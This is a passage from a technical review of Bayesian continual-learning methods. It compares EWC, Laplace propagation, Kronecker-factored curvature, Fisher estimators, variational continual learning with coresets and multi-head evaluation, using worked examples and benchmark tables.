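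*Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* presents evidence that synaptic intelligence approximates the square root of the Fisher information, which connects it to EWC even though the two methods look unrelated.

### The double-counting dispute

EWC and LP differ once there are three or more tasks. When task C arrives, Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalize moving the weights away from the solutions to both task A and task B. They add that the two penalties can be merged, since the sum of two quadratics is a quadratic. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objected that this counts the data from task A twice. The solution for task B was already a compromise with task A, so a single penalty around the latest solution is enough.

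Consider the running example with the observations 1, 2 and 0, leaving out the prior as EWC does. Both methods give an estimate of 1 after the first observation and 1.5 after the second. LP then has one penalty with precision 2, centred at 1.5, and the third observation brings the estimate to 1, the correct average. EWC has two penalties with precision 1, centred at 1 and 1.5. They merge into one quadratic with precision 2 centred at 1.25, so the final estimate is 0.83. This estimate gives the first observation a weight of 1/2, which is three times the second's weight of 1/6, and the third a weight of 1/3.

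Huszár points out that tuning the penalty weight separately for each task can hide this bias in experiments. A learner can also keep separate penalties if it corrects their centres. In the example, the second centre moves from 1.5 to 2, the value that the second observation alone supports. With corrected centres, a learner that regains access to an old data set can drop that set's penalty and train on the data again, much as in the original Laplace propagation.

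Kirkpatrick and his co-authors replied in 2018, defending the penalty as "empirically valid". Experiments since then have given mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues thought the extra anchors might be unnecessary but might also help slightly, and EWC slightly outperformed LP in their Permuted MNIST test. Ritter and colleagues ran a longer sequence of 50 such tasks and found instead that a single penalty kept accuracy higher than one penalty per task, especially with diagonal curvature. On a sequence of five image data sets, the two versions differed by at most 0.3 points. Huszár is right about the derivation, but the practical effect looks small. The single penalty is the better default for a long stream because its storage does not grow with the number of tasks.

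### Curvature that links weights

EWC and the usual form of LP keep only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. In the earlier example, the learner has observed the sum of two weights once, with noise variance 1. Raising both weights by 0.1 changes the sum by 0.2, so the penalty should be ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 nats, but the diagonal penalty is only 0.01. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged, so the penalty should be zero, but the diagonal penalty is still 0.01. The diagonal penalty is too weak in directions that harm old predictions and too strong in harmless ones. Increasing α corrects the first error but worsens the second.

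Ritter and colleagues replaced the diagonal approximation with Kronecker-factored curvature. For a single example, the curvature of one layer is exactly the Kronecker product of two small matrices, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The first matrix describes which inputs to the layer are active together, and the second describes how the loss curves with respect to the layer's outputs. Over a whole data set, the method averages each matrix separately and takes the Kronecker product of the averages, which only approximates the average curvature. It also ignores interactions between layers.

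A layer with 784 inputs and 100 units has 78,400 weights, so its full curvature matrix has about 6.1 billion entries. The two Kronecker factors have about 625,000 entries between them, around eight times as many as the diagonal. However, the sum of two Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product, so P_t = P_{t−1} + H_t generally can't be stored as a single pair of factors. The learner must either keep a pair for every task or approximate again.

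On the 50 permuted tasks, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units kept an average accuracy above 90%, almost as high as a network trained on all the tasks together. The five image data sets were harder: handwritten digits, printed letters, clothing, house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), in that order, with a separate output layer for each. These are the accuracies at the end:

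| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 77.4% | 57.6% | 77.2% |
| EWC (diagonal, one penalty per task) | 79.8% | 53.3% | 83.0% |
| Single penalty, diagonal | 81.8% | 53.8% | 82.7% |
| One penalty per task, Kronecker | 85.8% | 58.8% | 85.3% |
| Single penalty, Kronecker | 85.6% | 59.1% | 85.4% |

The better curvature approximation adds about 2.5 points on average, with most of the gain coming from the last two data sets. With the diagonal methods, the network retains the early tasks well enough but is too constrained to learn the later ones.

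Ritter and colleagues also used the old data to recompute the curvature of every old task at the latest weights. This made no significant difference, which seems to conflict with the logistic example. But the two batches in that example directly contradict each other and move the weight a long way, while a network with spare capacity can probably fit a new permutation without moving as far in the directions that matter. The test also left the means unchanged. In the logistic example, recomputing the curvature at −0.49 would raise the precision from 7.61 to 10.42 without moving the estimate closer to zero.

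Later work has applied Kronecker factors beyond small networks. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies both diagonal and Kronecker penalties to pre-trained models in which only a small set of parameters is trained. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) stores the factors from each task and uses them to limit changes in a model's internal representations without the old data. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the diagonal because it takes little compute, and leaves Kronecker factors to future work. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) is a tutorial on implementing the factors, with tests for checking the code.

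### Hessian, Fisher and the penalty weight

A precision matrix must not have negative curvature in any direction. At an exact minimum of J_t the Hessian meets this condition, but training usually stops a little short of one, so Ritter and colleagues use the Fisher matrix instead. Papers then compute "the Fisher" in several different ways. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five of them within EWC, tuning the penalty weight for each. Both benchmarks had five two-class tasks with separate output layers:

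| How the Fisher is computed | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all possible labels, all data | 99.1% | 84.9% |
| Average over all possible labels, 500 examples | 98.9% | 84.6% |
| One label per example, drawn from the model | 99.1% | 83.8% |
| The observed label (the "empirical Fisher") | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| Squared gradients of whole mini-batches | 99.1% | 83.4% |
| No EWC | 85.4% | 69.5% |

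The mini-batch version is probably the most common, because popular software libraries use it. It adds up gradients before squaring them, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. Two examples with gradients of +1 and −1 should give an average squared gradient of 1, but this version gives 0. Van de Ven recommends using the full average over labels and, if computing time is short, using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. On Split CIFAR-10, the version with 500 examples added only about 7% to the training time.

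These figures also support the suspicion that the original VCL comparison underestimated EWC on Split MNIST. Van de Ven's network had no protection against forgetting and still scored well above the EWC result in that comparison, although it was somewhat larger.

The best penalty weight differs by orders of magnitude between the mini-batch version and the full average, so copying a value from another paper is unsafe. The derivation gives a natural weight of N_A, the number of old examples, by which Huszár's formula multiplies the Fisher because the Fisher is an average over examples and the posterior depends on their total. If the code averages the new loss over N_B examples instead of summing it, the natural weight becomes N_A/N_B.

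Ritter and colleagues put the multiplier, whose natural value is 1, on each new Hessian and treat the tuned value as a test of the approximation. On Permuted MNIST the best value was 3. At 1 the network gradually forgot the first task, and at 100 it retained that task but learned new ones poorly. They take the need for a value above 1 as a sign that even the Kronecker approximation constrains the weights too weakly. They chose the multiplier by validation accuracy across all tasks at the end of the sequence, which a learner on a live stream could not do. A fair online comparison would fix the multiplier beforehand or tune it on a separate stream.

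Damping adds a constant to the diagonal so that no weight is completely free. LP has this built in, because its recursion starts from the precision of the prior. EWC drops the prior, so a weight with zero Fisher information can move without penalty.

### Examples the model already fits well

Two papers from 2026 trace many of EWC's failures to the empirical Fisher. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, found that the gradients used to estimate parameter importance can vanish, and proposed a correction for classifiers called logits reversal. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, explains the problem more generally. EWC weights each old example by the squared size of its loss gradient, so an example that the model fits confidently adds little to the penalty, even though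 later training can still make the model forget it.

In the logistic example, when the model gives the observed label a probability p, the true curvature of each label's loss is p(1 − p), but the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)². At p = 0.894, the true curvature is 8.4 times the empirical Fisher. With the empirical Fisher, the precision after the 20 positive labels is 1.23 instead of 2.90, and the negative labels then move the mean to −1.32 instead of −0.49.

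The empirical and true Fisher agree when the labels vary as the model predicts, so that about 11% of these would be negative. Supporters of the empirical Fisher argue that this happens at a good optimum, where the model's predictions approach the true distribution of labels. It doesn't happen for a network that fits every training label, because all the observed labels are then the likely ones. Using the true Fisher removes this error but not the whole problem, since p(1 − p) also shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, and local curvature doesn't measure how steeply the loss rises further away.

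Wiest's remedy is to divide each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the network's output. In the logistic example, every label then contributes exactly 1, however confident the model is. A small damping constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, but examples whose gradients are small compared with that constant still contribute little. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of everyday objects, the change raised accuracy over EWC by 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). It also stopped corrupted examples with high loss from dominating the penalty. However, the matrix generally no longer estimates the curvature of the log-posterior, so a learner can't treat its inverse as the uncertainty of the weights.

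## How approximation errors build up over repeated updates

VCL and LP replace the exact posterior after every batch and use the replacement as the next prior. Wang and Gorodetsky (2025), in *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches*, split the resulting error into two parts. Let p_t be the exact posterior after t batches and q_t the learner's approximation. Let q_t* be the posterior that an exact update would give if it started from q_{t−1}. For any distance d between distributions,

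d(p_t, q_t) ≤ d(p_t, q_t*) + d(q_t*, q_t)

The first term on the right is the inherited error, which comes from starting with the wrong prior. The second is the new error from the latest projection.

New error can arise because the chosen family doesn't contain q_t*, because random sampling makes the gradients noisy, or because training stops too early. Inherited error persists because the learner has discarded the data that would correct it. In the one-weight logistic example, the single pass of LP ended at −0.49 instead of 0, and processing the positive labels again brought the result to 0.01.

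### A family that is too simple

Suppose the exact posterior over two weights after the first batch is a Gaussian with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best mean-field Gaussian under the KL projection keeps the diagonal of the precision matrix, whose entries are 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.26. It is therefore overconfident about each weight, with a variance of 0.19 instead of 1, and even more overconfident about their sum, with a variance of 0.38 instead of 3.8. It is underconfident about their difference, with a variance of 0.38 instead of 0.2.

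The means are still correct, so the projection may do no visible harm yet. The harm appears at the next batch. Let that batch be one direct observation of the first weight, with value 1 and noise variance 1:

| | Exact | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight after batch 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the first weight after batch 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Mean of the second weight after batch 2 | 0.45 | 0 |

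The overconfident learner's variances are too small, so it moves its mean for the first weight too little. It doesn't move its mean for the second weight at all, because its approximation no longer includes the positive correlation between the two.

This helps explain why opinions differ on how much the mean-field restriction matters. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that it can limit predictions only slightly, since a network with independent weights can still produce complicated output distributions. Under mild assumptions, three sufficiently wide layers can express any predictive distribution. But he lists continual learning among the exceptions, because there the distribution over the weights itself matters.

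### Small batches

The mean-field family can fail more drastically when batches are small. Consider a minimal two-layer network that multiplies two weights, a and b, and predicts their product. Both weights have N(0,1) priors and the noise variance is 1. If N observations average 0.2, the best mean-field Gaussian predicts

0.2 − 6/N

when this is positive, and exactly zero otherwise. With 100 observations it predicts 0.14. With 20 it predicts 0, as if it had seen nothing, although the exact posterior predicts about an eighth. Once the mean of one weight leaves zero, the uncertainty in the other adds noise to the prediction. With 30 observations or fewer, the better fit doesn't make up for that noise and the KL penalty.

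Repeated updates make this worse. Suppose the same 100 observations arrive in five batches of 20, each averaging 0.2. The first batch leaves both means at zero but raises the precision of each weight from 1 to 5. The second batch would then need more than 50 observations to move the means, but it has only 20. The means stay at zero, the precisions rise again, and after all five batches the learner still predicts 0. If VCL learns nothing from the first batch of a stream split into small batches, later batches may be unable to correct this, so it helps to check what it has learned after the first batch.

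### Noise and unfinished training

Even if the variational family contains the right answer, VCL has to find it with noisy gradients. Farquhar traces part of the noise to the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussians. Almost every draw from a Gaussian over d independent weights with standard deviation σ lies about σ√d from the mean, in a thin shell that he calls a soap bubble. For the 89,610-parameter network in the first VCL experiment, that distance is about 299σ. Because the draws are so spread out, the gradient estimates have high variance. Farquhar proposes a "radial" distribution that keeps its samples closer to the mean.

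Stopping an update too early has a lasting effect because the learner's precision still increases as if the observation had been fully used. In the running example, the first observation should move the mean from 0 to 0.5. Suppose training stops halfway, at 0.25, but the precision still rises to 2. If all later updates are exact, the mean after three observations is 0.625 instead of 0.75. The later data have halved the error from 0.25 to 0.125, but the first observation will always count for half of what it should.

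An isolated early error fades on stationary data, but a learner that stops every update before it converges keeps adding new ones. Error from these incomplete updates is hard to distinguish from error caused by the approximating family. Longer training and new starting values improved VCL's scores with the same mean-field Gaussian, so a low score may not be due to the family.

### Bounds on the accumulated error

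Wang and Gorodetsky prove that an error in the prior can grow by at most a constant factor in one exact update, however large the error is. Write e_t for the new error at step t and K_t for the factor. After three batches,

d(p_3, q_3) ≤ e_3 + K_3 e_2 + K_3 K_2 e_1

The bound is linear in the new errors, so the total error stays finite if each new error does. It holds for any approximation method and for three standard distances, including total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

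For total variation, a valid K_t is the highest value of the likelihood divided by its average under the prior, so a surprising batch gives a large factor. In the running example, the factors for the three observations are about 1.8, 2.6 and 1.7, which together would allow an error in the original prior to grow almost eightfold. The bound limits the error but is a poor guide to its size. If we shift the prior mean slightly in this example, the resulting total variation distance halves over the three observations.

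Practitioners often see the total error shrink as data arrive, and Wang and Gorodetsky give sufficient conditions for the part inherited from earlier updates to shrink. They also show that, under certain conditions, a learner may do better with a less accurate projection now if it makes later posteriors easier to approximate.

Another approach is to bound the damage to predictions. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, measures regret, the total extra loss compared with a learner that knew the best fixed parameter θ* from the start. In regular models with a fixed number of parameters, the regret of exact Bayesian prediction grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T. Let ε_t be the typical distance between the exact posterior and θ*, and α_t the typical distance between the approximate and exact posteriors. The approximation then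 adds at most a constant times

ε_t · α_t + α_t²

to the expected regret of the next prediction. If both distances shrink like 1/√t, this cost shrinks like 1/t and adds up to something proportional to log T, so the fast rate survives. The approximation only has to improve as fast as the posterior narrows. A Gaussian with the right mean and too small a variance can meet this condition, because its error in width shrinks along with the posterior. A mean that stays a fixed distance away can't. With α_t stuck at 0.1, the squared term alone adds up to 100 over 10,000 rounds, while log 10,000 is about 9.

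Earlier guarantees were weaker. According to Ohn, *A Generalization Bound for Online Variational Inference* (2019) and related work gave regret bounds of order √T, where T is the number of rounds, except in one special case with a Gaussian family.

These results don't settle the question for VCL or LP. The distance α_t includes all the inherited error, so someone must first show that it shrinks for each method. Ohn does this for a Langevin sampler (which follows noisy gradients), a truncated sequence model and a sparse Gaussian process. He also cites 2026 work by Lee and co-authors, in which the accumulated error of sequential variational updates becomes negligible as the data grow. His own theorem assumes a single fixed target, so it gives no guarantee when the best parameter moves.

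### Anchoring to several old posteriors

A learner could also use earlier posteriors in case the latest one is wrong. Melo, Abate and Gal (2024) build a training objective on this idea in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*. The name comes from temporal-difference methods in reinforcement learning, which construct a learning target partly from earlier estimates.

The derivation starts from the VCL objective, E_q[log p(D_t | θ)] − KL(q ‖ q_{t−1}). Suppose that the previous projection was exact, so that q_{t−1} is proportional to q_{t−2} · p(D_{t−1} | θ). Substituting this into the KL term gives, up to a constant,

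E_q[ log p(D_t | θ) + log p(D_{t−1} | θ) ] − KL( q ‖ q_{t−2} )

The learner now goes back one posterior further and makes up the difference by training on the previous batch again. Repeating the substitution gives a version that goes back three steps, then four, and so on up to n. The n-step objective is the average of all n versions. Batch D_{t−i} appears in n − i of them, and each old posterior appears in one, so the result is

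E_q[ Σ_i ((n − i)/n) · log p(D_{t−i} | θ) ] − (1/n) · Σ_i KL( q ‖ q_{t−i−1} )

where i runs from 0 to n − 1. At n = 1 this is ordinary VCL. A second version, TD(λ)-VCL, gives older posteriors geometrically smaller weights. Its λ is unrelated to a forgetting factor.

Melo and colleagues present the new objective as equivalent to the old one, but their proof replaces each old posterior with the exact product. This is valid only if the earlier projections were exact, in which case there would be no accumulated error to repair. Otherwise, the two objectives have different optima, and any benefit comes from that difference.

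In the running example, with n = 2 at the third observation, the new objective gives the correct mean of 0.75 if all earlier updates were exact. If the second update stopped halfway, at 0.75 instead of 1, ordinary VCL ends at 0.56 and the two-step version at 0.66, which halves the error. If only the first update stopped halfway, both end at 0.625, because both old posteriors contain the mistake. The method can therefore reduce recent errors but not those older than its window. The correction also requires using the second observation again.

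In the main experiment, the learner faced ten Permuted MNIST tasks with one head. Methods that replay old data could use 200 examples from each of the two most recent tasks. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks at the end of the sequence, together with two harder benchmarks of ten image-classification tasks each:

| Benchmark | VCL | VCL with coreset | n-step | TD(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
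| Permuted MNIST | 78% | 81% | 88% | 89% |
| CIFAR100-10 | 66% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| TinyImageNet-10 | 51% | 54% | 56% | 56% |

On Permuted MNIST, the new objectives kept accuracy on the first task at about 80% to 85%, while it fell to between 50% and 60% with the two VCL baselines.

Melo and colleagues attribute the gains to using several posteriors, which stops individual errors from compounding. But their method also replays old data, which helps by itself. Ordinary training with the same replayed examples and no Bayesian penalty reached only 51% on Permuted MNIST, so replay alone can't account for the result. VCL with a coreset also had access to old examples and gained only three points, but it uses them in a separate optimisation step, whereas the new objective includes them in the main training. On TinyImageNet, the coreset brought VCL to within two points of the new methods, so most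 of the gain there could come from replay.

The ablations don't separate the effect of old posteriors from that of replay, because raising n adds old posteriors and old likelihood terms together. A cleaner test would keep the single previous posterior and add the replayed examples to the same training step. The two effects are also hard to separate in principle. An older posterior reflects less data, so anchoring to it without replay makes the learner retain less from recent tasks. Adding replay to plain VCL counts the replayed examples twice, because the previous posterior already reflects them.

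The implemented method also departs from the derivation. On Permuted MNIST, the n-step version used n = 5, which requires data from the four previous tasks, weighted 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, but the learner had examples from only two of them.

A bigger doubt is whether the VCL baseline was fully trained. It scored 78% here, compared with 90% in the original paper and 93% after the longer training of Swaroop and colleagues. The network is the same size, and for plain VCL this "hard" version of Permuted MNIST is no harder than the original, which already used a single head and, without a coreset, no old data. Melo and colleagues stopped training on each task after five passes without improvement, or after 100 passes at most, while Swaroop and colleagues used 800. Melo and colleagues gave all methods about the same computing time for tuning, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but much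 of the 11-point gain may come from making up for unfinished training. The experiment shows that the new objective works better under a short training schedule, but not whether it would still help a VCL baseline that had converged.

### Replacing the Gaussian with samples

If the mean-field Gaussian is the main problem, a much better approximation should prevent forgetting. Kessler and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to move through the space of weights and, if run long enough, produces samples from the true posterior. To make this practical, they used a small problem with five two-class tasks on points in a plane and a two-layer network with 10 hidden units.

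For each task they ran 20 sampling chains, discarded the first 1,000 steps and kept the next 10,000. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to use as the next prior, choosing the number of components by how well the mixture predicted held-out samples. The learner still forgot the earlier tasks and did little better than VCL with a single Gaussian and a single head. A second toy data set gave similar results.

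Kessler and colleagues conclude by elimination that the density fit is to blame. The network is large enough, since the same sampler reached an accuracy of 1.0 when it trained on all five tasks together. The sampling also appeared sound, because the chains had converged by the usual diagnostics. In their account, the mixture fitted to the samples removes probability from regions of weight space that matter for later tasks.

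They also checked that networks drawn from the mixture were as accurate on the current task as the original samples. This check can't detect the fault they suspect, because a region of weight space that hardly affects accuracy on the first task may still be needed for the second. For example, if a region holds 1% of the posterior after the first task, and the second task's data are a thousand times as probable there as elsewhere, the region should hold about 91% after an exact update. If the mixture gave it only 0.001%, it will hold about 1%.

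The argument by elimination also has a gap, because convergence diagnostics compare the chains with one another and can miss a region that no chain visited. Kessler and colleagues tried normalizing flows, which are more flexible density models, but these were sensitive to the random seed and numerically unstable as priors. The researchers therefore had no better density model for confirming the diagnosis.

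After the first task, the sampler was working from an approximate prior, so it no longer targeted the true posterior. An exact learner would have arrived at the joint posterior, which classified all five tasks perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show that exact sequential updating forgets. Exact updating does forget in the same paper's changepoint example, but there the cause is a misspecified model. The experiment shows that a posterior can look accurate on the current task and still be a poor prior for the next. It remains open how accurate the density would have to be to serve as a good prior, and whether the same fault explains forgetting in larger networks.

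### Mixtures inside VCL

A mixture can also replace the single Gaussian in VCL itself. *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* compares the two on Split MNIST, using three components. In the class-incremental version, the learner must choose among all ten digits without being told the task. In the domain-incremental version, it only has to say whether a digit is even or odd. These are the final average accuracies when a pre-trained network supplies fixed features and only the last layer learns:

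| What the learner carries forward | Class-incremental | Domain-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| VCL, single Gaussian | 25.2% | 79.8% |
| VCL, mixture | 27.7% | 77.5% |
| EWC | 73.4% | 83.0% |
| Original prior and stored examples, single Gaussian | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| Original prior and stored examples, mixture | 90.7% | 92.0% |

The mixture made little difference, but this is a weak test of mixtures because the exact posterior of a single classification layer with a Gaussian prior has only one peak. Several components can help more when the whole network learns. In that setting, both versions of VCL with a fully connected network scored about 10% on the class-incremental task, which is no better than guessing, while training on each task with no protection against forgetting reached 20%. Both versions had failed to learn, possibly because they trained for only 20 passes per task, so their scores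 can't be used to tell which family is better.

The EWC result suggests that the simple approximating family isn't the only reason for VCL's low score. EWC also carries forward a quadratic penalty that ignores correlations between weights, yet it scored 48 points higher on the class-incremental task. Unlike VCL, EWC had a penalty strength tuned on validation data.

The learners with the best results in the table keep 256 examples from each task and, at every step, train on these and the new data under the original prior. Because they never pass an approximate posterior forward, a projection error at one step has no effect on the next.

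## What stored examples and separate output layers contribute

Many published VCL scores come from learners that didn't rely on the propagated posterior alone. Some also kept a coreset of past examples. Others had a separate output layer, or head, for each task, and the experimenters specified which head to use. Either aid can prevent forgetting by itself, so a high score doesn't show how much the posterior retained. Experiments without these aids give a better estimate of what it retained.

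### Coreset VCL

Nguyen and colleagues added a coreset to VCL because they expected repeated projections to accumulate errors. The learner keeps a distribution q̃_t that covers everything outside the coreset. When batch t arrives, it takes four steps:

1. Choose the new coreset C_t from the old coreset and the new batch.
2. Update q̃_{t−1} on all the other points, including any that have just dropped out of the coreset. The result is q̃_t.
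3. Project again, this time multiplying q̃_t by the likelihood of the coreset: q_t = proj( q̃_t · p(C_t | θ) ).
4. Predict with q_t, then discard it. The next batch starts from q̃_t.

Because q_t is never passed on, no point is counted twice. Suppose the learner in the running example stores the first observation, 1, and uses the others, 2 and 0, to update q̃. After three batches, q̃_3 has precision 3 and mean 2/3. Adding the stored observation gives (3 × 2/3 + 1)/4 = 0.75, the exact posterior mean.

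In that example the coreset does not change the result, because the Gaussian was already exact. It does help in the one-weight logistic example, where 20 positive labels come before 20 negative ones and the single pass of LP ended at −0.49 instead of 0. A learner that stores five labels from each batch and uses Laplace's approximation for every projection ends at −0.27. Storing a quarter of the data removes nearly half of the error, because the stored labels enter the last step with their true likelihood.

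Nguyen and colleagues chose the stored points either at random or with the k-center algorithm, which spreads them across the input space at some extra computing cost. These were the average accuracies at the end of each sequence:

| Benchmark | Stored per task | VCL | VCL with coreset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 200 | 90% | 93% |
| Permuted MNIST | 5,000 | 90% | 95.5% |
| Split MNIST, multi-head | 40 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
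| Split notMNIST, multi-head | 40 | 92.0% | 96% |

On Permuted MNIST, storing a coreset of 200 examples per task, about 0.3% of the task's data, raised accuracy by three points. Larger coresets helped more, but with diminishing returns. Swaroop and colleagues later achieved the same three-point gain by training longer, without stored data.

On Split MNIST, the learner carried out the second projection separately for each task, using only that task's stored points. Just before a test on zeros and ones, for example, it updated its weights on stored examples of those digits. The method therefore requires task identity to select the stored points as well as the output head.

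### Storing what a Gaussian fits worst

Random and k-center selection are both meant to pick points that represent a task well. *Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks for Non-Stationary Data* (Kurle et al., 2020) uses an approximate posterior with two parts, a mean-field Gaussian and a memory of raw data. The memory instead holds the points whose likelihood terms the Gaussian can't approximate well, and each new batch updates both parts.

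A logistic model with one weight shows which points the memory should keep. For a positive label with input x, the loss is log(1 + e^(−xθ)), but a Gaussian can only represent a quadratic. A point can be scored by the gap between its loss and the quadratic that would replace it, measured at weights that are plausible under the posterior. Suppose the posterior is N(0,1) and the quadratic matches the loss at θ = 0 in value, slope and curvature. One standard deviation from the mean, the gap is about 0.0003 nats for x = 0.5 and 0.67 nats for x = 4. The Gaussian can represent the first point almost exactly, so the memory should keep the second.

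Points chosen this way are meant to correct the Gaussian. They needn't resemble the rest of the data, so they would make a poor training set by themselves. Kurle and colleagues report that their update improves on existing approaches for streaming data.

How representative points are chosen seems to matter little. Random and k-center coresets both reached 93% accuracy on Permuted MNIST. In *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference*, Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2022) compared random sampling with two schemes that favour points based on the model's predictions, and found that none was consistently better. Neither comparison tested Kurle and colleagues' selection rule, which depends on the form of the approximate posterior.

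### How separate heads prevent forgetting

In a multi-head network, each task has its own output layer, or head, and the tasks share only the lower layers. In VCL, a head stays at its prior until its task arrives, and training on later tasks doesn't change it. Learning a new task therefore can't overwrite an old task's head, whichever method protects the shared layers.

Separate heads also remove competition between old and new labels. According to *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), the prediction errors that drive learning depend only on the current task's outputs when heads are separate, but on every output in class-incremental learning, where the learner must choose among all the classes so far.

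Suppose a single-head network that has already learned the digit 1 is given its first 7 and assigns probability 0.9 to the label 1. For each output, the gradient of the loss is the predicted probability minus the correct value, so the output for 1 has a gradient of 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. Training pushes this output down, and after many sevens the network may stop predicting 1 at all. With separate heads, the output for 1 isn't part of the loss, so its gradient is zero.

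Using task identity is consistent with Bayes' rule, since the task label can be treated as another input. But it makes the problem easier, and *SPARS* (2026) notes that task identity is often unavailable in real applications. In Van de Ven's results on multi-head Split MNIST, where task identity is given and guessing scores 50%, a network with no protection against forgetting scored 85.4% and EWC scored 99.1%. The unprotected network therefore achieved most of EWC's margin over guessing without using a posterior.

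### Taking the aids away

Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argue that popular benchmarks favour methods that pass on a posterior. They propose five conditions for a realistic test:

- Later tasks resemble earlier ones.
- All tasks share one head.
- The learner isn't told the task at test time.
- It can't freely retrain on old tasks.
- There are more than two tasks.

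Single-head Split MNIST meets all five. On this test, VCL without a coreset and EWC both forgot the old tasks completely, and their accuracy came only from the latest pair of digits.

VCL did better with a coreset of 40 examples per task, so Farquhar and Gal tested whether the propagated posterior had contributed. They ran a coreset-only version that returned to the original prior at every task but, like coreset VCL, trained on the current task and then on the stored examples. They report in *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning* (2019) that this version performed exactly as well as coreset VCL, so the propagated posterior had added nothing on this benchmark.

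The coreset-only baseline in the original VCL paper was trained only on the stored examples, so it did badly even on the current task. Farquhar and Gal's ablation instead changes only the prior, so a comparison that uses coreset VCL should include it.

Farquhar and Gal also ruled out some simple explanations. Cycling through all five tasks five times didn't fix the poor performance of VCL or EWC, and multiplying VCL's prior term by 10, 100 or 1,000 gave no significant improvement. A larger multiplier should have helped if the old posterior had merely been too weak. They conclude that the prior term also pulls the weights in the wrong direction.

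Another variant trained the single-head networks as before, but at test time considered only the two digits in the relevant task. All the methods then did well on MNIST. The networks could still distinguish a 0 from a 1, but could no longer distinguish these digits from later ones. VCL's posterior may therefore preserve distinctions within a task even when its single-head score is close to that of a learner with no protection against forgetting. But the test didn't include such a learner, so it can't show how much of this retention was due to the posterior.

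Variational generative replay (VGR) did best on the single-head test, reaching 96%. VGR keeps the original prior and trains a generative model to produce imitations of the old digits, which it mixes with the new data. It stores this model instead of the original images. The full version took about 52 minutes, compared with 7 for coreset VCL, although a 10-minute version still reached 90%.

VGR's uncertainty was also better than VCL's at separating tasks the model had seen from tasks it hadn't. Farquhar and Gal measured this with a score of 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. VGR scored 1, while VCL scored 0.76 because it had become uncertain about many old tasks. This weakness matters if a learner is supposed to detect new tasks from its own uncertainty.

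### Class-incremental scores

Kessler and colleagues compared single-head VCL, multi-head VCL and ordinary gradient descent with a single head on Split MNIST. Single-head VCL was barely better than gradient descent at remembering past tasks, while multi-head VCL did much better. Multi-head VCL also outperformed their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo learner, which had a far richer posterior but only one head. They infer that multi-head VCL remembered past tasks because of its separate heads, not the propagated posterior.

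They then measured average accuracy in the class-incremental setting:

| Method | Stored examples per task | Split MNIST | Split Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | none | 33.0% | 32.8% |
| VCL with coreset | 200 | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| HIBNN | none | 85.5% | 43.7% |
| Function-space variational inference | 200 | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Prototype model | 200 | 93.7% | 82.7% |

A learner that knows only the last two digits scores about 20% on Split MNIST, so 33.0% indicates little retention. Rudner and colleagues report lower figures for single-head VCL, 17.7% without a coreset and 32.1% with 40 examples per task. In both sets of results, stored examples help but don't bring VCL close to the best methods. The coreset result in the table is also unstable, with a reported standard error of 18.6 points over ten runs.

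HIBNN, an earlier Bayesian method, stores no examples. It has several output layers and must choose among them itself, using the uncertainty of each layer's predictions. This worked well on digits but not on clothing, where the standard error was 20 points.

The top two methods both use stored data, so better Bayesian inference explains only part of their lead over plain VCL. But they also beat coreset VCL with the same number of stored examples, by about 40 points on Split MNIST and about 20 on Split Fashion-MNIST, so how a method uses those examples matters a great deal.

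### Constraining predictions instead of weights

Function-space variational inference penalizes changes in a network's predictions. Very different weights can produce the same predictions, and a small change in some weights can alter the predictions a lot, so distance in weight space is a poor measure of forgetting.

The method of Rudner and colleagues still keeps a mean-field Gaussian over the weights. It approximates the network as linear around the mean weights, which makes the output at any input x Gaussian too. The mean of this output is f(x), the prediction at the mean weights. Its variance K(x) is the sum, over all weights, of the weight's variance times the squared sensitivity of the output to that weight. At each selected input and for each output, the penalty is

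½ · [ log( K_old / K_new ) + K_new / K_old − 1 + (f_new − f_old)² / K_old ]

This is the KL divergence between two Gaussians, like VCL's penalty for a single weight, but it applies to outputs. To calculate it, the learner needs the old inputs but not their labels, because the previous network supplies the old predictions.

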